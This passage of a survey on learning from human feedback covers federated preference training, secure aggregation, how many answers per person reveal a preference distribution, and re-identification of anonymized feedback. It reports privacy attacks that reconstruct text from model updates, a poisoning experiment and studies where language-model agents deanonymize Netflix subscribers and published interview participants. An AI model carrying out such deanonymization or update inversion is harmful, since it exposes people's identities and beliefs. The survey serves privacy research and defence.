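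When the groups were unequal, the federated model leaned towards the majority and reached only 62% accuracy after ten local steps. Drawing clients evenly from the four groups in each round raised this to 92%, but the server then has to know each client's group. In a longer run, ordinary federated training reached 91% without that information, so knowing the groups mainly saved time.

The gains were much smaller with real people. For 34 annotators of Reddit summaries, accuracy after local training was 64.4% with discovered groups and 63.0% with ordinary federated training. With 50 test choices per person, a difference this small could be chance, though two larger models showed similar gains.

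*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a method that keeps part of the model itself private. Each client keeps a small add-on on its device and uploads only changes to the shared part of the model. In a test with five simulated clients and 120 comparisons each, the differences between the clients' updates shrank by 85% to 90% during training. Some of this happens in any training, but the design is also meant to produce it. The better the add-ons capture what is particular to each person, the less the developer can learn from the updates about how people differ.

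### What an update gives away

Ana's update in the first example is +0.3, so anyone who knows that the model predicted 50% can work out that she chose safety 80% of the time. Larger models make this calculation harder, but attackers can sometimes recover both the preferences and the training data.

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) showed that a server training a sketch-recognition model could use one client's update after a single training step to identify every category of object that client had drawn. The drawings it reconstructed looked like typical examples of those categories rather than the client's own drawings.

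Text can be easier to recover. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed passages from updates to Google's language model Gemma-3-4B. Even with light noise added, the recovered text scored above 70% on a standard measure of word overlap with the original. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and only analyses the updates it receives. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) assumes a dishonest server that sends out a tampered model, designed so that parts of the update reveal individual words. This attack works even when clients train and upload only a small add-on to the model.

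Other researchers consider the danger overstated. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, concluded that such attacks pose a limited threat to practical systems, partly because realistic local training makes reconstruction harder. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged an honest server unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised systems. Their finding doesn't cover text, where the newer attacks are stronger. But in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, clients took 30 training steps before sending an update, which should make an attack harder than if they had taken only one. For now, it is sensible to assume that an individual update may reveal private data, even if nobody has shown how often it would do so in federated preference learning.

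### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the main idea. Each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the random numbers cancel in the total.

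Suppose Ana's, Ben's and Cara's devices want to add up their safety choices, using arithmetic that wraps round at 100, as a clock does at 12. Ana and Ben agree on 41, Ana and Cara on 77, and Ben and Cara on 16. The person named first in each pair adds the number:

| Owner | True count | Calculation | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 + 41 + 77 = 126 | 26 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 − 41 + 16 = −23 | 77 |
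| Cara | 5 | 5 − 77 − 16 = −88 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | | 115, which wraps round to 15 |

Each message on its own looks random. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out, and it stays secure if an attacker controls up to a third of them and can watch everything on the server.

A total can still reveal one person's feedback. If the developer later collects the same counts from Ben and Cara alone, subtracting their total of 7 from the earlier total reveals Ana's 8. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) studies how an attacker can learn about one client even when the server receives only totals. Combining more clients' updates usually makes this harder. When Perifanis and Pavlidis combined the updates of five clients, the server's estimate of how many drawings belonged to each category became less accurate than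 guessing equal numbers for every category. But *SOMP* (2026) reports recovering text from updates that mix several samples, with the largest gains over earlier attacks when texts are long and batches are larger.

Secure aggregation also hides what a developer needs to study disagreement. The total of 15 safety choices out of 30 would be the same if each of the three people had chosen safety five times. The devices hold linked answers, but the developer receives little more than a pooled vote share. The minimum and adaptive rules can't use a total either, because they need a separate score from each client.

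*CQSA* (2026) points out that a server that can't see individual updates is less able to detect malicious ones. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, 30% of clients tried to make the model misread any sketch that contained a hidden mark. They succeeded 21.9% of the time under ordinary averaging and 1.8% when the server gave less weight to updates that pointed away from its own trusted data. That defence requires the server to inspect each update. In preference learning, it could also reduce the influence of sincere minorities, whose updates may point away from the trusted data simply because they disagree with it.

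*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) offers a partial compromise. The server groups clients whose updates point in similar directions, and the clients can disguise their updates by all shuffling the numbers in the same secret order. This doesn't change how similar two updates are, so the server can still group them. However, the server learns which clients resemble each other, and if one client leaks the order, the server can unscramble everyone's updates.

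### Adding up group statistics instead

A developer can learn how people differ, which a sum of updates hides, by having devices add up counts instead. Suppose 1,000 people each answer the ten questions, and each device puts a 1 in one of eleven boxes to record the number of times its owner chose safety, from zero to ten. Secure aggregation gives the developer the total in each box, which is the distribution of people's answers, without showing which box anyone is in.

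If everyone were indifferent, only about 11 people would choose safety at most once, compared with about 229 in the 75/25 population, with safety in place of A. The boxes therefore clearly distinguish two populations with the same pooled share. The developer could use the same method to count how many people gave the same answer twice.

The devices can also sort themselves into groups. The server sends out several candidate models, and each device picks the one that best fits its owner's history. The device then sends back a message with a slot for each model, with its update in the chosen model's slot and zeros in the others. The secure total contains one combined update for each group, and an extra counter gives the group's size. This amounts to fitting a mixture model without a central record of who is in which group. A longer history makes a device's choice more reliable. *EBS-CFL* (2025)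 presents a protocol with this aim, in which the server combines the updates within each group without seeing anyone's update or group. The protocol also filters out malicious updates, although the server can't read them.

How well such a design protects privacy depends on what each device sends to the server. *Secure Federated Clustering* (2022) warns about an earlier method in which each client summarised its data as a few cluster centres and sent them directly to the server, which could infer things about the private data. The paper's own protocol splits the numbers into pieces that reveal nothing separately and calculates distances from those pieces.

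Small groups remain exposed under any of these designs. If only one person picks a certain model, the group's total is that person's update. The developer can refuse to release totals for groups below a minimum size, but then loses the rarest preferences. Or each device can add a small share of random noise before masking its message, so that the total carries about as much noise as a trusted holder would have added. For counts, this is nearly as accurate as the central model of differential privacy, and nobody holds the raw answers. Combined updates contain many more numbers than counts do, so they need much more noise.

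The counts also have to measure the same thing on every device, but people ask their assistants different questions. A developer could send every device the same hundred pairs of responses and have each device's personal model predict its owner's choices. This would use the owner's whole history, but it would count the models' mistakes as people's opinions. For the 34 real annotators in Kim and colleagues' main test, even the best models predicted fewer than two choices in three correctly, so a population split into groups with firm opinions could look largely undecided.

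## Which assumptions let one or two answers per person suffice

Keeping linked answers on people's devices is a lot of trouble, and unnecessary if one or two answers per person are enough. Ge and colleagues prove that they can be. In their model, one comparison per person reveals the population's average preferences, and two linked comparisons reveal the whole value distribution. A single graded comparison, which records whether someone *strongly* prefers a response, can also reveal the whole distribution. Yet Shirali and colleagues prove that unlinked choices can't rank two responses by average utility. Both proofs are correct, but they rely on different assumptions about people.

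### Preferences of length one

Like Chidambaram and colleagues, Ge and colleagues treat a person's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's features. Suppose the features are how strongly a response favours safety and how warm its tone is. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 gains 0.8 units of utility from an extra unit of safety and 0.6 from an extra unit of warmth.

The model makes three main assumptions:

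- Utilities are linear in features that the developer knows.
- Everyone's weights have length one, meaning that their squares add up to 1 (here 0.64 + 0.36).
- The developer can ask about any direction, which means producing two responses that differ in any chosen mix of features.

In the basic version, people also choose without error. With two features, one can then picture a person's weights as an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge, and the difference between responses A and B as another arrow from the centre. The person chooses A if the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees, so A's vote share is the share of people whose arrows lie in one half of the circle. With more than two features, the circle becomes a sphere.

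### How single answers reveal the average

Suppose one person answers many questions in random directions, and the developer draws each answer as an arrow of length one from the rejected response to the chosen one. The arrows all lie within 90 degrees of the person's weights and spread evenly on either side, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along the weights. With two features, the average has length 2/π, or about 0.64, for every person, because rotating the weights and arrows together doesn't change that length. Multiplying the average by about 1.57 therefore recovers the weights.

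Averaging over people works in the same way, so a thousand people can answer one question each:

average weights = constant × average arrow from rejected to chosen response

If 60% of people care only about safety and 40% only about warmth, the average arrow is (0.38, 0.25). Multiplying by 1.57 gives (0.6, 0.4), the true average weights. These weights give the average utility of any response, so the developer can pick the best one.

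With this method, a developer can detect when a minority's strong preference outweighs a majority's weak one. Suppose 75% of people have a safety weight of 0.2 and care mostly about tone, with half of them preferring warm responses and half cool ones. The other 25% have a safety weight of −1 and don't care about tone. If two responses differ only in safety, the safer one wins by 75% to 25%. But the average safety weight is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.10, so the less safe response has the higher average utility. The developer can discover this by asking people to compare responses that differ in both safety and tone, because the majority readily give up safety to get the tone they like.

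### Opposite camps

Single answers fail when two equal groups have exactly opposite weights, because every pair then ties, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' example. Two populations of this kind can disagree about quite different things:

| Population | Weights (safety, warmth) |
|---|---|
| Divided over safety | half (1, 0), half (−1, 0) |
| Divided over tone | half (0, 1), half (0, −1) |

The average weights are zero in both. Because everyone's weights have length one, the variances of the weights must add up to 1 minus the squared length of the average, so the developer can infer how much people disagree in total. However, single answers don't show which features people disagree about, so the developer can't use them to identify the responses that would divide people.

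Linking two answers from each person can show whether a population is divided over safety or over tone. One question could offer a safer, warmer response against a less safe, cooler one, and the other a safer, cooler response against a less safe, warmer one. People in the population divided over safety pick the safer response both times or neither time, while people in the population divided over tone pick it exactly once. Each question on its own is a 50/50 tie in both populations.

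The proof extends this idea to the whole distribution. Call a quantity odd if it changes sign when all of a person's weights change sign, as a weight or its cube does, and even if it stays the same, as a square does. Ge and colleagues show that with one answer per person, the developer can recover the population average of every odd quantity by weighting each answer according to its question's direction. The developer can't recover the average of any even quantity from single answers, except constants. But the product of two odd quantities is even. A weight's square is the weight times itself, and its fourth power is its cube times the weight.

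The developer can therefore estimate the first factor from a person's answer to one random question, and the second from their answer to another. Each estimate is very rough, but the product of the two is right on average over many people. This gives the average of every power and product of the weights. These averages are called the moments of the distribution, and on a sphere, the complete set of moments determines the distribution.

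Economists had already found a case in which one answer per person is enough. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) also scales each person's weights to length one, because choices don't reveal the scale of anyone's utilities. Single choices show how many more people have a given set of weights than have its exact opposite. If everyone agrees about the sign of one feature's weight, no two people can have exactly opposite weights, so this difference reveals the full distribution. Shoppers, for example, all prefer to pay less. In chat feedback, the shared feature might be accuracy, if everyone prefers the more accurate of two otherwise equal answers. The assumption is testable, because it implies that some question would get a unanimous answer. But small errors in the vote shares can still cause large errors in the estimated distribution,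 so Gautier and Kitamura have to smooth their estimates.

### Why one graded answer can be enough

A graded question asks whether someone's utility gap exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two responses differ only by one unit of safety. In the population divided over safety, half the people strongly prefer the safer response and half strongly prefer the other, while nobody in the population divided over tone strongly prefers either.

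An ordinary question splits the circle through its centre, so people with exactly opposite values always fall on different sides and their answers cancel. A threshold moves the dividing line away from the centre, so opposites no longer cancel. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person is then enough to recover the whole distribution for almost every threshold.

With some thresholds, the developer can't tell certain populations apart. Suppose there are four equal camps, with weights of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With a threshold of about 0.71, a quarter of people would report a strong preference for any given response, whatever the question. The same would be true if people's weights were spread evenly around the circle. With a slightly different threshold, the two populations' results would differ only slightly, so the developer would need a great many answers to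 tell them apart. Ge and colleagues don't give a sample size for graded questions, because the error can become very large near thresholds like this one.

Graded answers also depend on everyone meaning the same thing by "strongly". Someone who rarely uses the word will look more moderate than they are. The developer must also know how far apart the two responses are, since a large difference can produce a strong preference in someone who cares only a little. Many preference datasets already record how strong each preference is, but recording it is not enough to interpret it this way.

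In *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements*, Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak study a related model with more informative answers. People and items are points on a line, and each person reports how far one item is from their ideal. Someone who reports a distance of 3 from an item at position 4 could be at 1 or 7. If answers are exact, the developer can still work out how many people are at each point by asking some people about one item and others about a second, and any two items will do. Random errors can make this impossible. In an example with five positions, the distribution was recoverable when answers in the middle of the range had a one-in-six chance of being one step too high and the same chance of being one step too low, but not when each chance was one in three.

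### How many people the methods need

Ge and colleagues prove that the number of people needed to estimate the average weights grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the permitted error. With ten features, it takes about 1,500 people to estimate the whole set of average weights with a typical error of 0.1. Features taken from inside a language model are far more numerous. Aouad and colleagues used 2,880 in an experiment, and the same accuracy with that many would take about 450,000 people.

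The second moments need two answers per person, and the number of people again grows in proportion to the number of features. These moments are enough to rank responses by average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Higher moments are much more expensive if people still give only two answers. The table shows how the proven bounds grow with the number of features, d, leaving out constants and logarithms:

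| Target | Answers per person | Growth with d | With ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 1 | d | 10 |
| Second moments | 2 | d | 10 |
| Fourth moments | 4 | d² | 100 |
| Fourth moments | 2 | (d + 1)¹⁴ | 380 trillion |

These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people. But the last row shows that a distribution can be recoverable from two answers per person and still require an impractical number of people. Some goals may also need many moments. For example, with ten features and utilities of at most 1, the available guarantee uses 200 moments to choose a small set of responses whose average utility is within 0.1 of the best possible.

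Estimation takes more people when their choices are inconsistent. Ge and colleagues extend their results on ordinary comparisons to models such as Bradley-Terry, in which the chance of a choice depends on the utility gap. The average arrow still points along a person's weights, but it is shorter. If the largest possible gap is 1, nobody picks the option they prefer more than 73% of the time. Estimating the average weights of two features then takes about 7 times as many people as it would if choices were consistent, and for ten features about 28 times as many.

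Noise increases the number of people needed much more for finer details. In the two-feature case, testing whether people form three evenly spaced camps would take about 2,000 times as many people as without noise. Noisy choices change smoothly as the question changes, which blurs the sharp boundaries that would reveal separate camps. With two answers per person, a developer could probably learn the broad shape of the distribution, but not much about small or closely spaced groups.

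### Why the positive and negative proofs don't conflict

The difference is easiest to see with only one feature. Weights of length one can then only be +1 or −1, so the average weight is

share who choose A − share who choose B

which is just the vote margin. In the mild majority from the care-home table, B has the higher average utility. The method counts the five people who favour A as +1 and the three who favour B as −1, reports an average of +0.25 and picks A. It has recovered the average exactly as its assumptions define it, but those assumptions removed the differences in strength between people.

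Shirali and colleagues' proof depends on differences in the size of people's utilities. Their diluted population combines hugely magnified utilities with complete indifference, and requiring each person's weights to have length one rules out both.

With several features, the assumption is less restrictive. A person can care a lot about safety and little about tone, as in the 75/25 example, and single answers from the population will reflect that. But the assumption still requires everyone to have the same total amount of caring to divide among the features. This is somewhat appealing as a principle of fairness, because nobody gains influence by having stronger feelings about everything. However, it would poorly describe a population in which some people badly need good answers about elderly care and others are only curious.

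The total also depends on the units the developer uses to measure the features. Suppose half the people have weights of 1 for safety, 2 for warmth and 0 for length, and the other half have −1, 0 and 1. Scaling each group's weights to a vector of length one gives safety weights of 0.45 and −0.71, so the average favours the less safe response. If the developer records warmth in units a quarter of the size, every warmth score becomes four times as large, and the first group's weight for warmth falls from 2 to 0.5. The scaled safety weights are then 0.89 and −0.71, so the average favours the safer response even though nobody's preferences have changed. Features taken from a language model have no natural units, so this dependence is a serious weakness in practice.

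### Very similar responses

A developer can sometimes recover the average without assuming that everyone's weights have the same length. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that, in a standard economic model of choice among several products, one can recover the distribution of people's weights even when the products' features vary only locally. Aouad and colleagues draw on this line of work for a condition under which a developer can recover the average from pairwise choices. The condition is that the differences between responses vary continuously and include very small ones.

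Small differences help because the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight near zero:

vote share for A ≈ ½ + ¼ × average utility gap

In the earlier tied vote, 75% of people had a gap of +0.62 and 25% had a gap of −2.94. Suppose the developer can write two responses that differ in the same way but only a tenth as much. The gaps become +0.062 and −0.294, and A's share falls from 50% to 49.3%. Multiplying this shortfall by 4 and then by 10 gives the correct average gap of −0.27.

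This lead would reach twice its standard error after about 22,000 votes. If a few people had much stronger preferences, the responses would have to be even more similar, and the number of votes needed would grow without limit as those preferences got stronger. This agrees with Shirali and colleagues' proof that no fixed number of votes is enough for every population.

The method relies heavily on the exact form of the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that when two options differ only slightly, even people who care intensely about the topic are almost as undecided as everyone else. In practice, some people may always reject the option with the slightest hint of a position they dislike, while others may not notice the difference and choose at random.

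### What repeated answers reveal without a utility model

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) considers a large set of coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. If a developer has no features or utilities and repeats one question, each person is like one of these coins, with their own chance of choosing A. Tian and colleagues show that from t answers per person, the developer can learn the first t moments of the distribution of these chances and nothing more.

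One answer per person reveals only the average chance of choosing A. A second answer from each person adds the variance, so linked pairs can distinguish indifference from disagreement. If AA, AB, BA and BB each occur a quarter of the time, the variance is zero, so nearly everyone must have a chance close to 50%. In this special case, two answers per person are enough to determine the whole distribution.

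Usually they don't, as the 75/25 population and its mirror image showed. The same is true of these populations:

| Population | Votes for A | AA | BB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third always choose A, the rest choose it 25% of the time | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| One third never choose A, the rest choose it 75% of the time | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 28.1% |

Only a third answer separates them, although one has a firm minority for A and the other a firm minority for B.

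Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance people's estimated chances would have to move to match the true distribution. With one answer per person, a population in which everyone is equally likely to choose A or B looks the same as one in which half always choose A and half always choose B. These populations are 0.5 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.25 from one of them. With two answers, the populations in the table are 0.33 apart, so any estimate is at least about 0.17 from one of them. With t answers per person, no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4t), however many people take part. Tian and colleagues' method has an error of order 1/t when there are enough people.

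Tian and colleagues' method is more accurate than estimating each person separately, which has an error of order 1/√t for t answers per person. If everyone is indifferent and answers ten times, about 11% of people will choose A at most twice or at least eight times by luck alone, so a histogram of their individual results would suggest real disagreement. The method looks for a distribution of chances that would produce the observed results, so it can show that everyone is undecided.

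In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show that a simpler method does as well, which is to pick the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable. The psychologist Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s with scores on short tests. The method's error is of order 1/t, where t is the number of answers per person, until t reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of people, N. After that it falls more slowly, as 1/√(t log N), which they prove is the best possible rate. The method needs only the number of people who chose A zero times, once, twice and so on, so devices could report these totals through secure aggregation.

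This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' claim that two answers are always enough, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Tian and colleagues repeat one question and assume nothing about how it relates to others. Ge and colleagues ask different people different pairs of questions, and the shared features connect all the answers. If those features explain people's preferences, the variety of questions makes up for the lack of repetition.

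Average utility is still uncertain even when the distribution of chances is known, because chances of 99% and 99.9% are close together but correspond to Bradley-Terry utility gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

### People with an ideal point

With linear utilities, someone who likes more safety always wants still more, but many people want a moderate amount. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favourite position and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) study what single, error-free answers reveal in this model in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*.

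One or two answers per person can reveal a good deal if people's ideal responses lie on a single line and each person prefers the response closer to their ideal. Suppose the line runs from 0 (stay at home) to 10 (move into care now). Someone who chooses between responses at 2 and 4 shows which side of 3 their ideal is on. If 20% of people prefer the lower response when the midpoint is 3, 50% when it is 5 and 85% when it is 8, then 20% of ideals lie below 3, 30% between 3 and 5, 35% between 5 and 8, and 15% above 8. More midpoints would give a finer picture, and each person would still answer only once. Under these assumptions, the share preferring the lower response can't fall as the midpoint rises, so a clear fall would show that people don't lie on a single line.

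With two or more features, the vote shares on a fixed list of questions no longer determine how many people are in each region. With two features, three questions can create seven regions, but there are only four independent facts about them: the three vote shares and the total of 100%. In an example from Tatli and colleagues, four of the regions could hold 30%, 40%, 10% and 20% of people, or 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%, with the same vote share on every question.

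Assuming that people occupy only a few regions helps in some cases. For example, a unanimous answer to one question rules out every region on the other side. But the feedback can be ambiguous even when only two regions are occupied. Tatli and colleagues also propose assuming that neighbouring regions contain similar numbers of people. This produces a single distribution, but partly by assuming that the distribution is smooth, so it could hide a small, distinct group.

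A developer who doesn't want to add assumptions can instead report limits on how many people share a combination of preferences. If 80% choose A on one question and 70% choose C on another, between 50% and 70% of people must prefer both A and C. This range gets wider as the votes get closer.

The failure comes partly from the fixed list. A 1936 theorem by Cramér and Wold, which Ge and colleagues cite, shows that a distribution in many dimensions is determined by its one-dimensional projections. If the developer could ask about every direction and every midpoint, one error-free answer per person would reveal all the ideal points. In Ge and colleagues' model, every dividing line passes through the centre, so ordinary questions never provide that variety of midpoints.

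### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator estimates only the ranking of responses by average utility. Majority votes are enough to reveal that ranking when people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average.

Standard reward training fits the vote shares. The sign estimator instead maximizes the number of individual votes predicted correctly, ignoring how confident each prediction is. If its predictions match the majority's choice for every pair, they also follow the true ranking. With linear utilities, this reveals the direction of the average weights but not their length, and it gives no information about how much weights vary between people.

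Training on the exact count of correct predictions is computationally hard. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the training software has no gradient to follow. Aouad and colleagues start with a smooth approximation of the count and gradually sharpen it, which lets the rest of the training procedure stay the same. The error in the estimated direction shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about 8 times as many votes. With ten features, earlier estimators that allowed equally general populations could need 1,024 times as many.

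The experiment tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. Standard training's estimate of the average weights was off in direction by 63 degrees, and the sign estimator's was off by 41, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The sign estimator also ranked fewer pairs wrongly (about 8%, compared with 12% or 13%). It did better than a mixture model that was given which answers came from the same person, even though the simulated population wasn't exactly symmetric.

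An error of 41 degrees is still large, and a language model supplied all the preferences. In the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Aouad and colleagues add tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several methods that model groups. These tests are useful evidence that the method works as a training technique, but weaker evidence about average utility, because nobody knows the true average in a real dataset.

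The symmetry assumption fails in the cases that most worry critics of pooled voting. Suppose 70% of people have a gap of +1 in favour of A and 30% have a gap of −3. A gets 52.6% of the vote, but the average gap is −0.2, which favours B. The sign estimator would choose A, just as standard training would.

### Checking the assumptions

A developer could test for this kind of asymmetry with a small linked panel. When the vote between responses A and B is tied, symmetry implies that as many people would choose A three times in a row as would choose B three times in a row. In the 75/25 population with the tied vote, the difference between these two shares would reach twice its standard error with about 1,100 people.

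The assumption that everyone's weights have length one is harder to test. If people choose without error, multiplying someone's utilities by ten changes none of their answers, so no set of choices could show that the assumption is wrong. If choices are noisy, a panel could test it by answering random questions twice. If everyone's weights had the same length, everyone would contradict themselves equally often in the long run. But this test would only compare how consistent people are, which may not reflect how much they care.

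The table lists the main options. Mixture models assume a limited number of groups, and response-time methods assume a model of how people decide.

| Assumption | Answers per person | What is recoverable | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utilities, weights of length one, questions in every direction | 1 | Average weights | Check that pairs with the same feature differences get the same vote share, and that repeated answers are equally consistent for everyone |
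| The same | 2, linked | Whole distribution | The same, plus a check that earlier answers don't influence later ones |
| The same, plus a shared meaning of "strongly" and known distances between responses | 1 graded | Whole distribution, for almost every threshold | Compare how readily panel members say "strongly" across many random questions |
| Linear utilities, weights of length one, and agreement on the sign of one feature | 1 | Whole distribution | Look for a question with a unanimous answer |
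| Linear utilities, Bradley-Terry choices and very similar responses | 1 | Average weights | Check that the estimated average settles down as responses become more similar |
| Symmetric differences around the average | 1 | Ranking by average utility | Compare AAA with BBB on tied pairs |
| Ideal points on a line, choices without error | 1 | Share of people between any two tested midpoints | Check that the share preferring the lower response never falls as the midpoint rises |
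| Independent repeated answers, no utility model | t, linked | First t moments of people's chances of choosing A | Vary the order of responses and the time between repeats |

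## Whether chat feedback stays anonymous once names are removed

Even when a method needs only one answer per person, the developer also holds whatever came with that answer, which in chat feedback usually includes a conversation. Developers often treat these records as anonymous once they have deleted names, email addresses and account numbers. Recent experiments show that such records can sometimes still be linked to a person, although most of the experiments used records that reveal far more than a vote does.

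### Three sources of exposure

A single choice between two responses reveals almost nothing about who made it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, point out that 33 bits are enough to single out one person among everyone on Earth. If users split evenly between A and B, learning that someone chose A halves the number of people it could be, which is one bit. A rarer choice reveals more: if only 5% of people choose B, a vote for B reveals 4.3 bits, but among a million users that still leaves 50,000 candidates. An outsider also has nothing to compare the vote with, because there is no public record of how people answered the care-home question.

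A feedback choice can still harm someone whose identity is already known, such as a paid annotator. Jiang and colleagues note that preferences on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

Three other parts of a feedback record can reveal who someone is:

| Source | Invented example | What an outsider could compare it with |
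|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | "I teach the only Latin class in a town of 4,000, and my mother has just had a second stroke" | A school's website |
| Pattern of one person's ratings | 60 choices stored under one code | Another set of ratings by the same person |
| Accompanying details | Postcode, date of birth, time of the click | A voter roll or a server log |

The oldest of these findings is that details stored with feedback can identify the person who gave it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A developer can reduce this risk fairly easily, for example by storing an age range instead of a birth date. Patterns of ratings and conversations are harder to anonymize because the details that identify someone are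 often the ones the developer wants to study.

### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced names with codes but kept the films, ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

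Their algorithm compares the few ratings the attacker knows with every record and gives points for similar ratings and dates. Films with fewer ratings count for more, so a film with 100 ratings gets 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000. To avoid false matches, the algorithm accepts the best record only if it scores well above the second best.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
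|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of which may be wrong, without dates | 84% |

Two ratings were often enough to identify a record because a film, a rating and an approximate date together provide much more than one bit of information. Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits. With two dated ratings, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits on average, so each dated rating provided roughly 8.

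These percentages come from simulated attackers, who received fragments of real records. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried a real attack, comparing the dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found convincing matches for two users. Nobody confirmed these matches, but the best matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidates, and gaps that large are very unlikely to occur by chance. One user's Netflix record contained ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that the user had not rated publicly.

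Netflix said it had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances and found at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. Much heavier noise might have stopped the attack, but it would have damaged the correlations between films that the contest was about.

Chat ratings are harder to trace in this way. Netflix subscribers rated the same films, and some also rated films in public, but a thumbs-up on a private conversation has no public counterpart. Tracing becomes easier if a developer asks everyone the same questions and a second dataset contains the same people's answers, perhaps because they work for two annotation companies. Suppose each question divides people evenly, the questions are unrelated, and a person gives the same answer in both datasets 80% of the time. Each shared question then provides 0.28 bits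 of identifying information, so finding one person among 480,189 would take about 70 questions. A code that links an annotator's answers to hundreds of shared questions could therefore be enough to identify them, though one that links only two answers would fall far short.

### Language models repeat the attack

The Netflix attack required specialists to design an algorithm for one dataset. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether language-model agents, which can run code and work through a task in several steps, could do the same from general instructions. They drew 1,000 Netflix subscribers at random and gave the agents a few of one subscriber's ratings. Half of these ratings were off by one star, and the dates were off by up to 21 days. The agents had to find the right record among the 1,000, and the researchers repeated the test with three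 different samples. The table gives the percentage of subscribers found:

| Ratings known | Classical method, 14-day tolerance | Classical method, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the gap between 79.2% and 56.0% in the sparsest setting. The fairer comparison is with 60.2%, because a 14-day tolerance rejects some correct records when dates can be off by 21 days. With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method, and its results varied widely between samples. A pool of 1,000 is also much easier to search than the full dataset. The test is stronger evidence that the attack has become easy to carry out than that it has become much more powerful.

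Unlike the classical method, agents can also work with text. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for their own names. For 10 of the 40, an agent with web access proposed a specific person whom the researchers could corroborate from public sources. This rate of one in four doesn't apply to search histories in general, because the researchers chose histories that were rich in detail.

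### The published interviews

Records of people talking to an AI system are closer to chat feedback. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and several teams then tried to identify the participants. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) covers the scientists. Ko and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues also studied that group. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews.

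| Study | Interviews examined | Matches accepted | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 4.8% of 125 |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists | 6 | 4.8% of 125 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 7.2% of 125 |
| Wen and Li | All participants | 43 | 3.4% of 1,250 |

None of the researchers had a list of the participants' names, so all of these matches are judgements. A language model gave Li seven matches with a rating of very high confidence. Li compared the transcripts with the publications in detail and upheld six. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review. Each match links an interview to a publication, which doesn't always settle who was speaking, because a paper, unlike a dissertation, may have several authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four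 minutes.

The agent used by Lermen and colleagues named 11 of the 33 scientists and gave no name for the other 22. As far as the researchers could judge, nine of the names were right, a precision of 82%. They rejected the other two because details in the transcripts contradicted the people's academic profiles.

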